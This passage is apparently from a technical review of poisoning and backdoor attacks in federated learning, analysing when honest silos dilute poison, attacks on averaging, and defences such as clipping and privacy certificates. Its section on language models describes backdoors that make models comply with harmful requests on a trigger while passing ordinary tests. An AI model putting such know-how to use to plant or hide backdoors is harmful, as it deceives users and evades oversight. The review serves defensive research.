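Honest samples almost never carry a backdoor's trigger, so nearly all samples with the trigger are poisoned, however much clean data the federation holds. Two early studies gave different impressions of how serious targeted attacks are. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) found that success depended heavily on the fraction of attackers and that simple defences contained the attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) relabelled one class as another and found that a small share of malicious participants could do considerable damage to the relabelled class. Newer experiments test dilution better because they use larger models and vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately.

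### Honest silos barely oppose a trigger

The parabola model needs only one change to cover backdoors. Let $v$ be the strength of the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer, with $v = 0$ in a clean model. One poisoned silo pulls $v$ towards $A$, so its update is $c\,(A - v)$. Each of the $N-1$ honest silos pulls $v$ back towards zero with an update of $-hv$. Under equal weights, $v$ settles at

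$$v = \frac{c}{c + (N-1)\,h}\,A .$$

If honest silos pull on $v$ as strongly as the poisoned one, so that $h = c$, this is the familiar $A/N$. But honest data usually produce little gradient on $v$. In softmax regression, a sample's gradient is proportional to its features, so if the attacker marks a corner that is black in every honest scan, the honest gradient for that corner's parameters is zero. Then $h = 0$ and $v$ rises to $A$.

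| Honest pull relative to the poisoned silo's | Final $v$, 5 silos | Final $v$, 50 silos |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% of $A$ | 2% of $A$ |
| 10% | 71% | 17% |
| 1% | 96% | 67% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the honest pull is zero, more silos only delay the attack. With $c = 0.1$, the link reaches half its final strength after about 34 rounds with 5 silos and 346 with 50. A short training run could therefore end before the backdoor works.

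In a deep network the honest pull is probably above zero, because the parameters that respond to the trigger also respond to ordinary features. The trigger must also outweigh the rest of the input. For example, a tumour is still visible in a scan after the trigger is added, and the honest silos have trained the model to recognise tumours. The attack may therefore fail on almost all inputs until $v$ passes some threshold, and then succeed on most of them.

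Whether a backdoor works also depends on which parameters the silos train. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), ten clients train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed image network. A trigger can work in this setup only if it changes the fixed network's output in a direction that the final layer can associate with the target class.

### The number of poisoned samples

If clean samples do not oppose the trigger, the attacker may need a certain number of poisoned samples rather than a certain percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The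 datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50.

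The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Models of different sizes acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

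The larger models had more parameters as well as more clean data. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset some of the dilution from the extra clean data. But Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered most. In a second set of experiments, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

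The same pattern held for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The attacker wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, gave the same result. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and kept its general abilities, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

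*SilentCall* (2026) reports similar results for backdoors in AI agents that use software tools. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000 poisoned examples. This is a much narrower test of dilution, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The required number also clearly depends on the task, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

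### From central training to users in one silo

In all these experiments, one developer trained on one dataset. A bank that trains on its customers' records does much the same within each round, so the results are directly relevant to dilution among users. They suggest that a larger silo may be no safer. If a backdoor needed 250 poisoned records, they would be 2.5% of a silo with 10,000 records and 0.025% of one with a million. If each compromised user supplied 100 records, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow, three compromised users would be enough in either silo.

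Their limit of 0.1% of users is also less reassuring here, because it allows 1,000 compromised accounts in a bank with a million customers. A percentage is a sensible measure when wrong labels compete with right ones, but even a small percentage of a large silo can be many poisoned examples.

The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, much more than a typical bank transaction, so a model that classifies transactions may need a different number of poisoned examples. Clean data also sometimes weaken a backdoor. In earlier work on training from human preferences, a universal backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. Souly and colleagues did not test whether averaging across silos would dilute the poison further.

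### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned datasets had little effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task.

In one study's main experiment, researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and the copy never answered in German. Next, they added lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in reply to users with other names or none. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the copy answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72% of the time, and everyone else's in English.

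Training on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the largest mixture required, produced no German answers. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and still no clean ones, at most 4% of answers were in German. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

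Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), and the model can link the hidden trait, German, to either one. Fine-tuning favours small changes, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task makes up most of the example. That link has no effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only possible cause.

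Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears in a conversation with the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{b}{n_p} + \dfrac{b}{a + q\,n_c}} .$$

Here $a$ and $b$ describe how strongly training resists a link to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $q$ is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. For identical tasks ($q = 1$) and the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $b = 1{,}500$, the formula gives the following.

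| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Fraction of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 3% |

Clean data help the attacker up to a limit that depends on the number of poisoned examples. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor. Once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, further clean data weakened the backdoor. Ordinary dilution therefore still occurs, but only beyond that limit.

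The type of clean data also matters. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero, as did removing the names from all the examples.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small digit classifier. They trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. They then tested it on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch added, though these digits had never carried the patch in training. The classifier labelled only 9.8% of these images as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data, so in this experiment the clean data mainly extended an existing backdoor to other digits.

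This result complicates the dilution argument because other users in a silo supply this kind of clean data. A hospital's clean scans come from the same machines and have the same format as the poisoned ones, but lack the trigger. An auditor who trained a model only on a suspicious batch could find the batch harmless and approve it.

It is less clear what happens when the contrasting examples are in other silos. The poisoned silo would train on its own data for a whole round before the server averaged its update with the others, so the two kinds of data would never be in the same batch. The training method could also matter, since the German backdoor did not appear at all with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the adaptive method AdamW. The language experiments used two small models, and almost all of the experiments trained only a small set of added parameters, so they are too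 limited to show that the effect would occur in every federation.

### Backdoors among ten organisations

The most direct test of averaging is *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026). Ten clients with similar data fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models to answer trivia questions. All ten followed the training procedure, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, for instance from public datasets. The trigger was either a set of rare letter combinations or the ordinary word "Firstly". Training lasted 100 rounds, with one pass through the data in each.

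The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. It depended strongly on how many clients had poisoned data.

| Clients with poisoned data | Poison share in each of them | Share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | below 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | above 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | above 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 93% to nearly 100% |

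The first row supports dilution. Nine clean clients were enough to stop a backdoor in the tenth, although the trigger appeared nowhere in their data. This fits a model in which honest training partly counteracts the trigger's effect and the attack fails below a threshold. Alternatively, 100 rounds may have been too few for the attack to succeed. Only a tenth of the affected client's data was poisoned, so a client with mostly poisoned data would have been a harder test.

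In the second and third rows, poison spread over all ten clients was at least as effective as twice as much poison in four of them. One likely reason is that a client's updates push the model less towards the backdoor once the client's own copy has learned it. More poison in that client then adds little, while poison in another client adds a new push in the same direction. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor's contribution to the updates rose quickly, peaked and then declined during training.

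Spreading poisoned data across clients can therefore make a backdoor more dangerous than concentrating it, even when the overall share of poison is tiny. Robust aggregation rules are also less effective against spread poison. Krum, a simpler version of Multi-Krum, kept the attack's success rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but not when most did. *ProtegoFed* (2026) found existing defences ineffective in cross-silo fine-tuning when every organisation's data contained some poison, because the server then has no clean majority.

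Backdoors also work with very little poisoned data when more clients are malicious. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) let an attacker control 20% of the clients and poison 1.25% of the data, all in one class of CIFAR-10. If that rate refers to the compromised clients' own data, about 0.25% of all samples were poisoned. Across ten training set-ups, the attack's success rate was between 85.6% and 96.5%, and the model kept more than 80% accuracy on clean images.

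These ten set-ups are not typical, because Syros and colleagues searched a grid of settings and kept those in which the attack was successful and hard to notice. The backdoor was generally weaker when clients made 10 or 20 passes through their data per round instead of 2 or 5. Changing the number of local passes in the same federation could therefore affect whether dilution appears to work.

### Which backdoors survive a realistic test

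Published attacks often rely on favourable conditions, such as attackers who all take part in the same rounds. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks under the same rules. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round, and the FEMNIST experiments used 3,550 clients, with 30 per round. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients and poisoned 20 of every 64 samples those clients trained on, or about 3% of all the training data. The attack began after normal training had finished and lasted 300 rounds. Training then continued for another 300 rounds without any attack.

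The results below are for plain averaging with equal weights. The success rate is an average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. "Lifespan" is the number of later rounds in which the success rate stayed above 50%, so a lifespan of 299 means the backdoor lasted essentially to the end of the test.

| Type of trigger | Success, CIFAR-10 | Lifespan | Success, FEMNIST | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
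| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Pattern split among the attackers | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Unusual images instead of a pattern | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

On average, one in ten clients was compromised in each CIFAR-10 round, comparable to one compromised silo among ten. The fixed pattern still succeeded more than half the time, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw almost no success with one affected client. The compromised clients in *BackFed* had three times the poison share and three times as many rounds, which probably explains part of the difference. The tasks and models also differed considerably.

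In the split-pattern attack, each attacker trains on one piece of the trigger, and the complete pattern is supposed to activate the backdoor after training. The attack had looked strong when all the attackers took part together, but it mostly failed when the server chose clients at random. When Dao and colleagues restored simultaneous participation, it became stronger and more durable. Compromised silos in a cross-silo federation would take part in every round, so the failure under random selection is little reason to expect the attack to fail there.

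The figures for optimised patterns probably overstate the effect of poisoning. These attacks use the shared model to shape the trigger so that it resembles features the model already associates with the target class. On CIFAR-10, such a trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything. Dilution can't remove that weakness because poisoned data didn't cause it.

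Replacing the mean did not reliably solve the problem. Against the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, Krum cut the success rate from 58.2% to 5.1%, but the trimmed mean raised it to 82.6%. *Defending the Edge* (2025) simulated ten silos that all took part in every round. One established defence left the backdoor working on more than 60% of triggered inputs. The paper's own defence, which looks for unusual patterns in how the clients' models represent data, reduced this to 1–2% with almost no loss of accuracy.

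### Medical images

Evidence from medical data is more limited. *Secure yet fragile* tested backdoors in medical models that combine images and text. Under plain averaging, the attack's success rate reached 99.93% on images of tissue samples (PathMNIST) and 100% on images of kidney cells (TissueMNIST). Under FedPer, a training method in which each client keeps part of the model to itself, the success rate was 0% on abdominal scans, but the model remained highly vulnerable on the kidney cells, so a good result on one type of image is weak evidence about another.

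In *Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification*, Kumar, Mohan and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that alters only the regions of an image that matter most to the classifier and adjusts the strength of the changes to avoid attention. They tested it on chest X-rays, microscope images of lymph nodes and photographs of skin lesions, and report 44.49% lower test accuracy with 24% image distortion by their own measure.

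That figure measures lost accuracy on test images, not the success rate of a hidden trigger, so it belongs with the untargeted attacks. The paper's abstract also doesn't give the number of hospitals or the share compromised. The result suggests that an attacker can do a lot of harm with small changes to images, as one would expect from the earlier CT experiment, in which one centre had noisy scans. It doesn't show how the harm would change with more honest hospitals.

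### A few clients that pull together

Dilution relies on honest updates reinforcing one another. When clients have very different data, their updates point in different directions and partly cancel. A hundred updates of equal length at right angles to one another have a combined length only ten times that of a single update, which ten coordinated attackers can match by sending identical updates of the same length.

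Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, studied such an attack, called CollaPois, in which all compromised clients steer the shared model towards the same backdoored model. They tested it with 5,600 clients on short texts labelled by sentiment and with 3,400 clients on FEMNIST, and the server chose about 1% of clients in each round.

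With 1% of clients compromised, the backdoor worked 91.25% of the time on FEMNIST. On the sentiment data, it was 25.56% more successful than ordinary data poisoning, the best of the older attacks. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the success rate exceeded 70% for 15% of the honest clients, even with robust training methods.

Lai and colleagues also derive the smallest share of compromised clients that can move the shared model towards the backdoored one in a single round. If honest updates oppose the attack at an average angle of $\mu$ radians with variance $\sigma^2$, and attackers scale their updates by a factor between $s_1$ and $s_2$, the share is

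$$\frac{2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}{s_1 + s_2 + 2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2} .$$

The formula correctly shows that a wider angle lowers the share, but its derivation replaces the cosine of the angle with $1 - \mu^2/2$, which is inaccurate for wide angles. At 80 degrees with no variance, $s_1 = 0.9$ and $s_2 = 1$, the formula gives 2.6%, while the exact cosine gives about 15%. The theorem is therefore poor support for the claim that a handful of clients suffices, and the experiments are better evidence.

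Differences among clients' data had only a modest effect on the attack's success rate, which was 83.33% when the data were most dissimilar and 79.89% when they were most alike. Most of the attack's strength must therefore come from coordination rather than from differences among the honest clients.

The experiments show that a backdoor can affect some honest clients much more than others. On FEMNIST, the backdoor worked 98.49% of the time for the worst-affected 1% of honest clients but only 31.60% of the time for the least-affected half. The worst-affected clients had mixtures of labels similar to the attackers'. In a federation of hospitals, the hospitals most similar to the compromised one may be at the greatest risk.

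The attackers in CollaPois write their own updates, so it is a model poisoning attack and not a counterexample to the claim by Shejwalkar and colleagues. In ordinary data poisoning, the compromised clients' updates were about as scattered as the honest ones, because each client's update still reflected its own data. The experiment also used thousands of clients, which makes it much more like a federation of phones than one of silos.

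### How long a backdoor lasts

Honest training can wear a backdoor away after the attacker stops, but if it opposes the trigger only weakly, which is what lets the trigger in, the backdoor also fades slowly. In the simple model above, $v$ then shrinks by a fraction $h$ in each round. It halves in about seven rounds if $h$ is 0.1, but takes almost 700 if $h$ is 0.001.

After installing the German-language backdoor, Souly and colleagues trained the models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor worked almost perfectly in every case at first, but its success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the training data. In *BackFed*, the fixed-pattern backdoor lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 but only 48 on FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues also found that a higher server learning rate made the model both acquire and lose a backdoor faster.

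Attackers can design backdoors to persist. *SPA* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes the model represent triggered inputs much like ordinary members of the target class. Three malicious clients attacked for 100 rounds, and the attack's success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds of honest training. Conventional backdoors faded sooner because honest updates gradually diluted their more unusual changes to the model.

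A larger group of attackers can make a backdoor more effective. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested backdoors on small photographs with 10%, 15% and 25% of participants compromised. The backdoor worked at 10%, and at 15% and 25% its success rate reached nearly 100% and remained stable. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of surveillance systems, attacks in every round reached an average peak success rate of 77.1% under plain averaging, compared with 56.7% for occasional attacks. Some backdoors settled at a lower success rate after the attack but did not disappear, so a stable model could still contain a backdoor.

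*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for relying on honest training. In its system, a model's owner picks one trainer at a time, and each continues from where the last stopped. A backdoor needs a certain number of malicious steps, and enough honest steps in a row erase it. Suppose the owner picks a malicious trainer 10% of the time and the backdoor needs three malicious steps. If honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, the attack takes 30 steps on average. If each honest step resets that progress, the three malicious steps must come in a row, which takes about 1,110 steps on average.

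Seddik and colleagues' defence combined honest training with random selection of trainers, checks on about 10% of the steps, and penalties for trainers caught cheating. It also depended on the attacker not knowing when training would end, since an attacker who knew could poison the last few steps and leave no time for the backdoor to fade.

Few of these conditions hold in cross-silo training. A compromised silo takes part in every round, and the members may well know how many rounds are planned. Data poisoning can also continue after the attacker leaves. If someone altered a hospital's records once, the hospital would keep training on them in every later round until it found and removed them.

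## Silos that can send any update, and clipping as a remedy

Under plain averaging, dilution fails against a silo that writes its own update, however many honest silos there are.

### Cancelling the division by N

Suppose that $N$ silos have equal weights and that an attacker in one of them wants the server's average update to be some vector $v$. If the honest updates add up to $H$, the attacker sends

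$$\Delta = Nv - H,$$

and the average becomes $(H + Nv - H)/N = v$. The attacker multiplies $v$ by 5 in a federation of 5 and by 50 in a federation of 50. Under size weights the multiplier is one divided by the silo's weight, so a hospital with 2% of the data also multiplies by 50. Adding honest silos changes the multiplier and nothing else. This is how one participant defeats any weighted average in the theorem by Blanchard and colleagues.

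The server does not reveal $H$, but an attacking silo can estimate it. The shared model changes by the average update in each round, so the silo can multiply the last change by $N$ and subtract the update it sent. This gives $H$ for the previous round, which is often close to the current value because honest updates often change little between rounds. The silo takes part in every round, so it can correct an error in its estimate in the next one.

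Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum as a replacement for the mean. Its guarantee requires $N > 2f + 2$ silos when $f$ of them are bad, so a federation needs at least five silos to tolerate one bad silo and seven to tolerate two. The four-centre CT federation described earlier would be too small to tolerate any.

### Attacks on simulated silos

A minority of silos can destroy a model this way. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of clothing images across 50 silos with similar data. When five silos reversed the sign of their updates, the error rate under plain averaging rose from 10.6% to 96.4%, worse than the 90% expected from random guessing. The attackers probably sent much longer updates than the honest silos did, because five reversed updates of normal length among 45 honest ones would leave the average pointing the right way, at 80% of its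 usual length.

Guo and colleagues' own method hides an attack in a small part of the network. The attacker poisons only those parameters, cuts their connections to the rest of the model, and adjusts the whole update until its length and direction resemble those of an honest one. Under plain averaging, the hidden attacks did less harm than the crude reversal, with an error rate of at most 50.8%, because there was no filter to evade. Under Multi-Krum they did more harm, raising the error rate to as much as 36.1%, compared with 10.8% for the crude reversal.

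In Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, the attackers do not communicate with one another or see any honest silo's update. Each computes a normal update $\phi$ and sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|},$$

where $\mu$ depends on how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds. With ten of 50 silos compromised, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.5% to 10.0%, which is the level of guessing. With eight of 40 compromised, accuracy on clothing images fell from 85.0% to 29.7%.

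Mouri and colleagues say they disagree with Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. For silos, however, that conclusion covers only data poisoning, which Mouri and colleagues themselves describe as minimally effective. They also argue that coordinated attacks on several hospitals or companies are unrealistic, and their example of an uncoordinated attack is malware that spreads among phones. Their experiment measures what happens once an attacker controls a fifth of the silos, but does not address how an attacker would gain that control.

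*FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) directly compares data poisoning with model poisoning in three small federations. In each, two silos were malicious and could see every honest update. One federation classified skin images from six hospital-based silos. The table gives its mean F1 scores over the last five rounds under plain averaging. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with 1 as the best possible value.

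| What the two silos do | Photographs, 5 silos | Satellite images, 7 silos | Skin images, 6 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Train on flipped labels | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Enlarge their updates | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Move every parameter against the honest direction | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shift the honest average by about one standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

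Two silos make up between 29% and 40% of these federations, so the damage from flipped labels is unsurprising. Those models still worked to some extent, but enlarged updates from the same two silos made the models unusable. The subtler attack in the last row ruined the photograph classifier, which started from random parameters, but did little to the other two models, which started from pre-trained networks.

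### When poisoned data can imitate an arbitrary update

The gap between flipped labels and arbitrary updates is not a law of nature. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that it disappears in one kind of federation. In personalised federated learning, each silo $i$ keeps a model $\theta_i$ of its own, and the server keeps a shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

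$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\rho - \theta_i\|^2 .$$

The loss $L_i$ makes each silo's model fit its own data, and the second sum keeps the silos' models close to the shared one. Suppose a silo could steer $\rho$ to some target by sending dishonest gradients that settle at a fixed value. By the theorem, the silo could then bring $\rho$ as close to the target as it likes by following the training procedure on some dataset. The converse also holds.

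Suppose the model has one parameter. The shared model settles at the average of the silos' models, where the second sum is smallest. If the honest silos have so much data that their models stay near 0, the attacker needs a local model of 50 to move $\rho$ to 1 in a federation of $N = 50$ silos. Instead of multiplying the update by $N$, they can generate records from a model whose parameter is 50 and supply enough of them for the silo's training to recover that value.

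The proof requires convex losses, which excludes neural networks, and a constant server learning rate. It also requires that a silo with enough data can recover its own preferred model whatever the other silos send. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression can satisfy this last condition in their personalised setting, but an ordinary federation has one model for everybody, so no silo keeps its own. The theorem also puts no limit on how much data the attacker supplies, and the dataset needed to reach a given target depends on the honest silos' data.

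Neural networks need a different approach. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) adapted a technique for reconstructing private training images from their gradients. They first computed a harmful gradient, such as one that would make the average point opposite to the honest direction. Then they searched for images whose gradients came as close to it as possible. On CIFAR-10, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced the classifier to random guessing.

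These images had valid pixel values and labels. An attacker can adjust only 3,072 numbers in each image, far fewer than the network has parameters, so the image can only approximate most harmful gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues found data poisoning less effective overall than sending the gradients directly, although its worst effects were as severe.

Their attacker knows the model's current parameters, the training algorithm and the aggregation rule, has a separate sample of similar data, and makes new poisoned images at every training step. A silo receives the shared model only once per round, and its local copy changes with every step after that. To make new images for each step, the attacker would have to work inside the silo's training software, where they could usually replace the update directly. Poisoned data might still be the better choice for the attacker if the federation audits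 its members. As Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, a participant who poisons data can hand over the whole dataset and prove that every computation was correct.

An intruder who alters hospital records once, without seeing the model, does not meet the conditions of either result. They control only part of the silo's data, cannot aim at a target that depends on the other silos, and cannot adjust the poison as training proceeds. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier data poisoning attacks on neural networks, which attackers prepared once, lowered performance only slightly. If the intruder can change only labels, Peng and colleagues' bound for plain averaging also limits the damage. Data poisoning is therefore weaker under the conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed, but this is because the attacker has limited access and knowledge.

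### Restoring dilution by clipping

An attacker can cancel the division by $N$ only if the server accepts very long updates. Norm bounding, or clipping, removes that option. Before averaging, the server replaces each update with

$$\Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right),$$

which keeps its direction but reduces its length to $\tau$ if it was longer. With equal weights, $f$ compromised silos out of $n$ then add at most $f\tau/n$ to the length of a round's average. One silo contributes at most $0.02\tau$ in a federation of 50 and $0.2\tau$ in a federation of 5. Under size weights the limit is the silo's weight times $\tau$, so a hospital with half the data could still contribute $0.5\tau$.

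Clipping stops attackers from gaining an advantage by multiplying their updates. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, let malicious clients multiply their updates by 1, 50 or 100 while the server clipped every update and added noise. The attacks were about equally successful at all three settings.

The effect of the limit on one round depends mostly on the honest updates. If the honest silos all send updates of length $\tau$ in the same direction, one silo pushing the opposite way reduces the average to $0.96\tau$ with 50 silos and $0.6\tau$ with 5, so training slows but continues. When the honest silos differ, however, their updates partly cancel. The attacker can stop progress completely once the average of the honest updates shrinks to a quarter of $\tau$ with 5 silos, or 2% of $\tau$ with 50.

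Small pushes can also add up. In the parabola model, let each honest silo cover a fraction $c$ of the distance to its optimum at 0 in every round, while one compromised silo always sends $+\tau$. The shared model stops moving when the two sides balance, at

$$\theta = \frac{\tau}{(N-1)\,c}.$$

The table uses $\tau = 1$ and $c = 0.1$. Its last row is for a parameter that honest data do not affect, such as the link between a backdoor's trigger and the attacker's label.

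| One compromised silo | 50 silos | 5 silos |
|---|---|---|
| Largest push in one round | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Final shift when honest silos pull back | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Resulting loss for the honest silos | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| Shift after 100 rounds when nothing pulls back | 2 | 20 |

With 50 silos, the final shift is ten times the largest push in one round, and with 5 silos it is more than twelve times. Honest updates shrink as the model approaches its optimum, but the attacker can keep sending updates of the maximum size. Where honest data do not counteract the shift at all, clipping only limits the speed of the attack.

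A smaller $\tau$ reduces every number in the table, but eventually it shortens honest updates too and slows training. It can also distort the average, because silos that take more local steps or have unusual patients tend to send longer updates, so clipping reduces their influence more. Benjamin and colleagues reset $\tau$ each round to the median length of all the updates. The limit then falls as honest updates shrink, and a minority of attackers cannot raise it above the length of the longest honest update.

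The objective used by Farhadkhani and colleagues allows a similar remedy without clipping by the server. If training penalises the distance $\|\rho - \theta_i\|$ instead of its square, each silo's pull on the shared model is at most $\lambda$, however extreme its data. This change was effective against data poisoning in their experiments.

### What length does not reveal

Benjamin and colleagues also tested centred clipping. On the skin images, it scored between 0.00 and 0.27 under the three strongest attacks, compared with 0.77 without an attack. When two of six silos are malicious, their combined update after clipping can still be up to half as long as that of the four honest silos, and longer relative to theirs if the honest updates partly cancel. An attacker can also keep an update within the permitted length and concentrate the changes on many small parameters that matter to the model.

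*FedSECA* therefore limits each parameter's change as well as the length of the whole update, and averages only the values that agree with a weighted vote on whether the parameter should go up or down. No attack pushed its score on the skin images below 0.45. But even when nobody attacked, it scored only 0.51 on those images, about a third lower than the 0.77 for plain averaging.

A server with its own trustworthy data can check the direction of updates more directly. FLTrust, the defence that Mouri and colleagues recommend, computes a reference update from a small dataset on the server and reduces the influence of updates that point in other directions. With FLTrust, their attack on the 50 CIFAR-10 silos caused a loss of 8.8 points instead of 76.5. However, the server's data must resemble the federation's. On a dataset of shoppers' records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the server's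 class mixture became more skewed. FLTrust also failed against one of Guo and colleagues' hidden attacks, with an error rate of 57.6% when ten of 50 silos were malicious.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a more effective one. Xie and colleagues derive certificates, which guarantee that a prediction stays the same under any attack by up to a certain number of clients. They base these guarantees on differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that no single participant has much effect on the outcome. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if changing one participant's data changes the probability of any set of outcomes from $p$ to at most $e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean each participant has less influence.

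To achieve this, the server clips every update to length $\tau$, adds up the clipped updates, adds random noise proportional to $\tau$, and divides by the number of participants. Now take one test image. Let $F_A$ be the model's average confidence in its preferred class over many random training runs, and $F_B$ its average confidence in the runner-up. The preferred class stays the same for any number of malicious clients below

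$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}.$$

The certificate covers whatever those clients do to their data or updates. It also applies to an image with a backdoor trigger, if the model trained without an attack classifies that image confidently enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.63$ and $\delta = 0.0029$, the formula gives the following results for a two-class task.

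| Confidence in the two classes | $K$ | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.3 | none |
| 90% and 10% | 1.7 | 1 |
| 99% and 1% | 3.4 | 3 |
| 100% and 0% | 4.5 | 4 |

These privacy values come from one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, in which 200 clients trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The best-protected images were certified against about four malicious clients, or 2%. Without an attack, the model was 97% accurate on a task that ordinary classifiers solve almost perfectly. More noise lowers $\varepsilon$, which raises $K$ at first, but it also makes the model less confident, and beyond some point $K$ falls again. The certified number was also lower when the clients' data differed more.

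Such a certificate would require much more noise in a federation of five hospitals. The server divides the noise by the number of participants, so each parameter receives ten times as much noise with 5 silos as with 50. The experiment with 200 clients also gained privacy from choosing only 20 at random in each round, which is not possible when every silo always takes part. A model that barely changes when one of five hospitals changes all its data also cannot have learned much from any of them.

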